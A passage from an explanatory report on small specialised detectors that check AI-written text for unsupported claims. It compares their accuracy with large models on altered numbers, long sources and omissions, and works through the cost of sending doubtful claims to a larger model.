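| A missing fact | Not compared | Fox and colleagues built their detectors from general models. |

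The small specialised model's lead on altered numbers is good evidence for specialised training because it detected more errors than a 2026 frontier model and raised fewer false alarms. This evidence applies to changes like those in the training data. The result for partial support is from 2023 and used GPT-4, which is a poor guide to what current models can do.

The result for long sources probably exaggerates MiniCheck's weakness. MiniCheck was trained to check single claims, whereas *LongNovel* asked for a verdict on a whole summary and counted unusable replies as wrong. The gap on claims that require several steps of inference is more reliable, since Seo and colleagues gave every detector one claim at a time. That gap is also smaller for ClearCheck than for MiniCheck, so it depends on training as well as size.

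Detectors like MiniCheck check a text claim by claim, so they miss omissions. In principle, they could find omissions if the medical note were treated as the source and each fact from the consultation as a claim to check against it. This would resemble the fact-by-fact method that Fox and colleagues used, but with a cheaper model doing the checking. A larger model might still have to list the facts.

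### What the extra accuracy costs

Small detectors are most attractive when there are many claims to check. A text split into 20 claims needs 20 verdicts, and a developer who uses a detector's verdicts to train another model may need millions. Seo and colleagues consider large models impractical for that purpose. Training ClearCheck took about five hours on eight A100 GPUs, although generating its training examples required a model with 405 billion parameters.

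MiniCheck measured a 400-fold cost saving over GPT-4 in 2024, but the ratio could be quite different for current models. A frontier model also costs more per verdict when it reasons at length than when it answers directly.

As a compromise, a small detector can check every claim and pass the doubtful ones to a large model. If the small detector costs 1/400 as much as the large model and passes on 20% of the claims, the total is about 20% of the cost of using the large model throughout. The combination is therefore about 5 times cheaper than the large model, compared with 400 times for the small detector alone, and the saving depends almost entirely on the share of claims passed on.

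This also works only if the small detector has low confidence in its wrong verdicts. The classifier gave its wrong verdict on the HoVer claim about the rugby player's team with almost complete confidence, so a system that passed on only low-confidence claims would have accepted that verdict without using the larger model.
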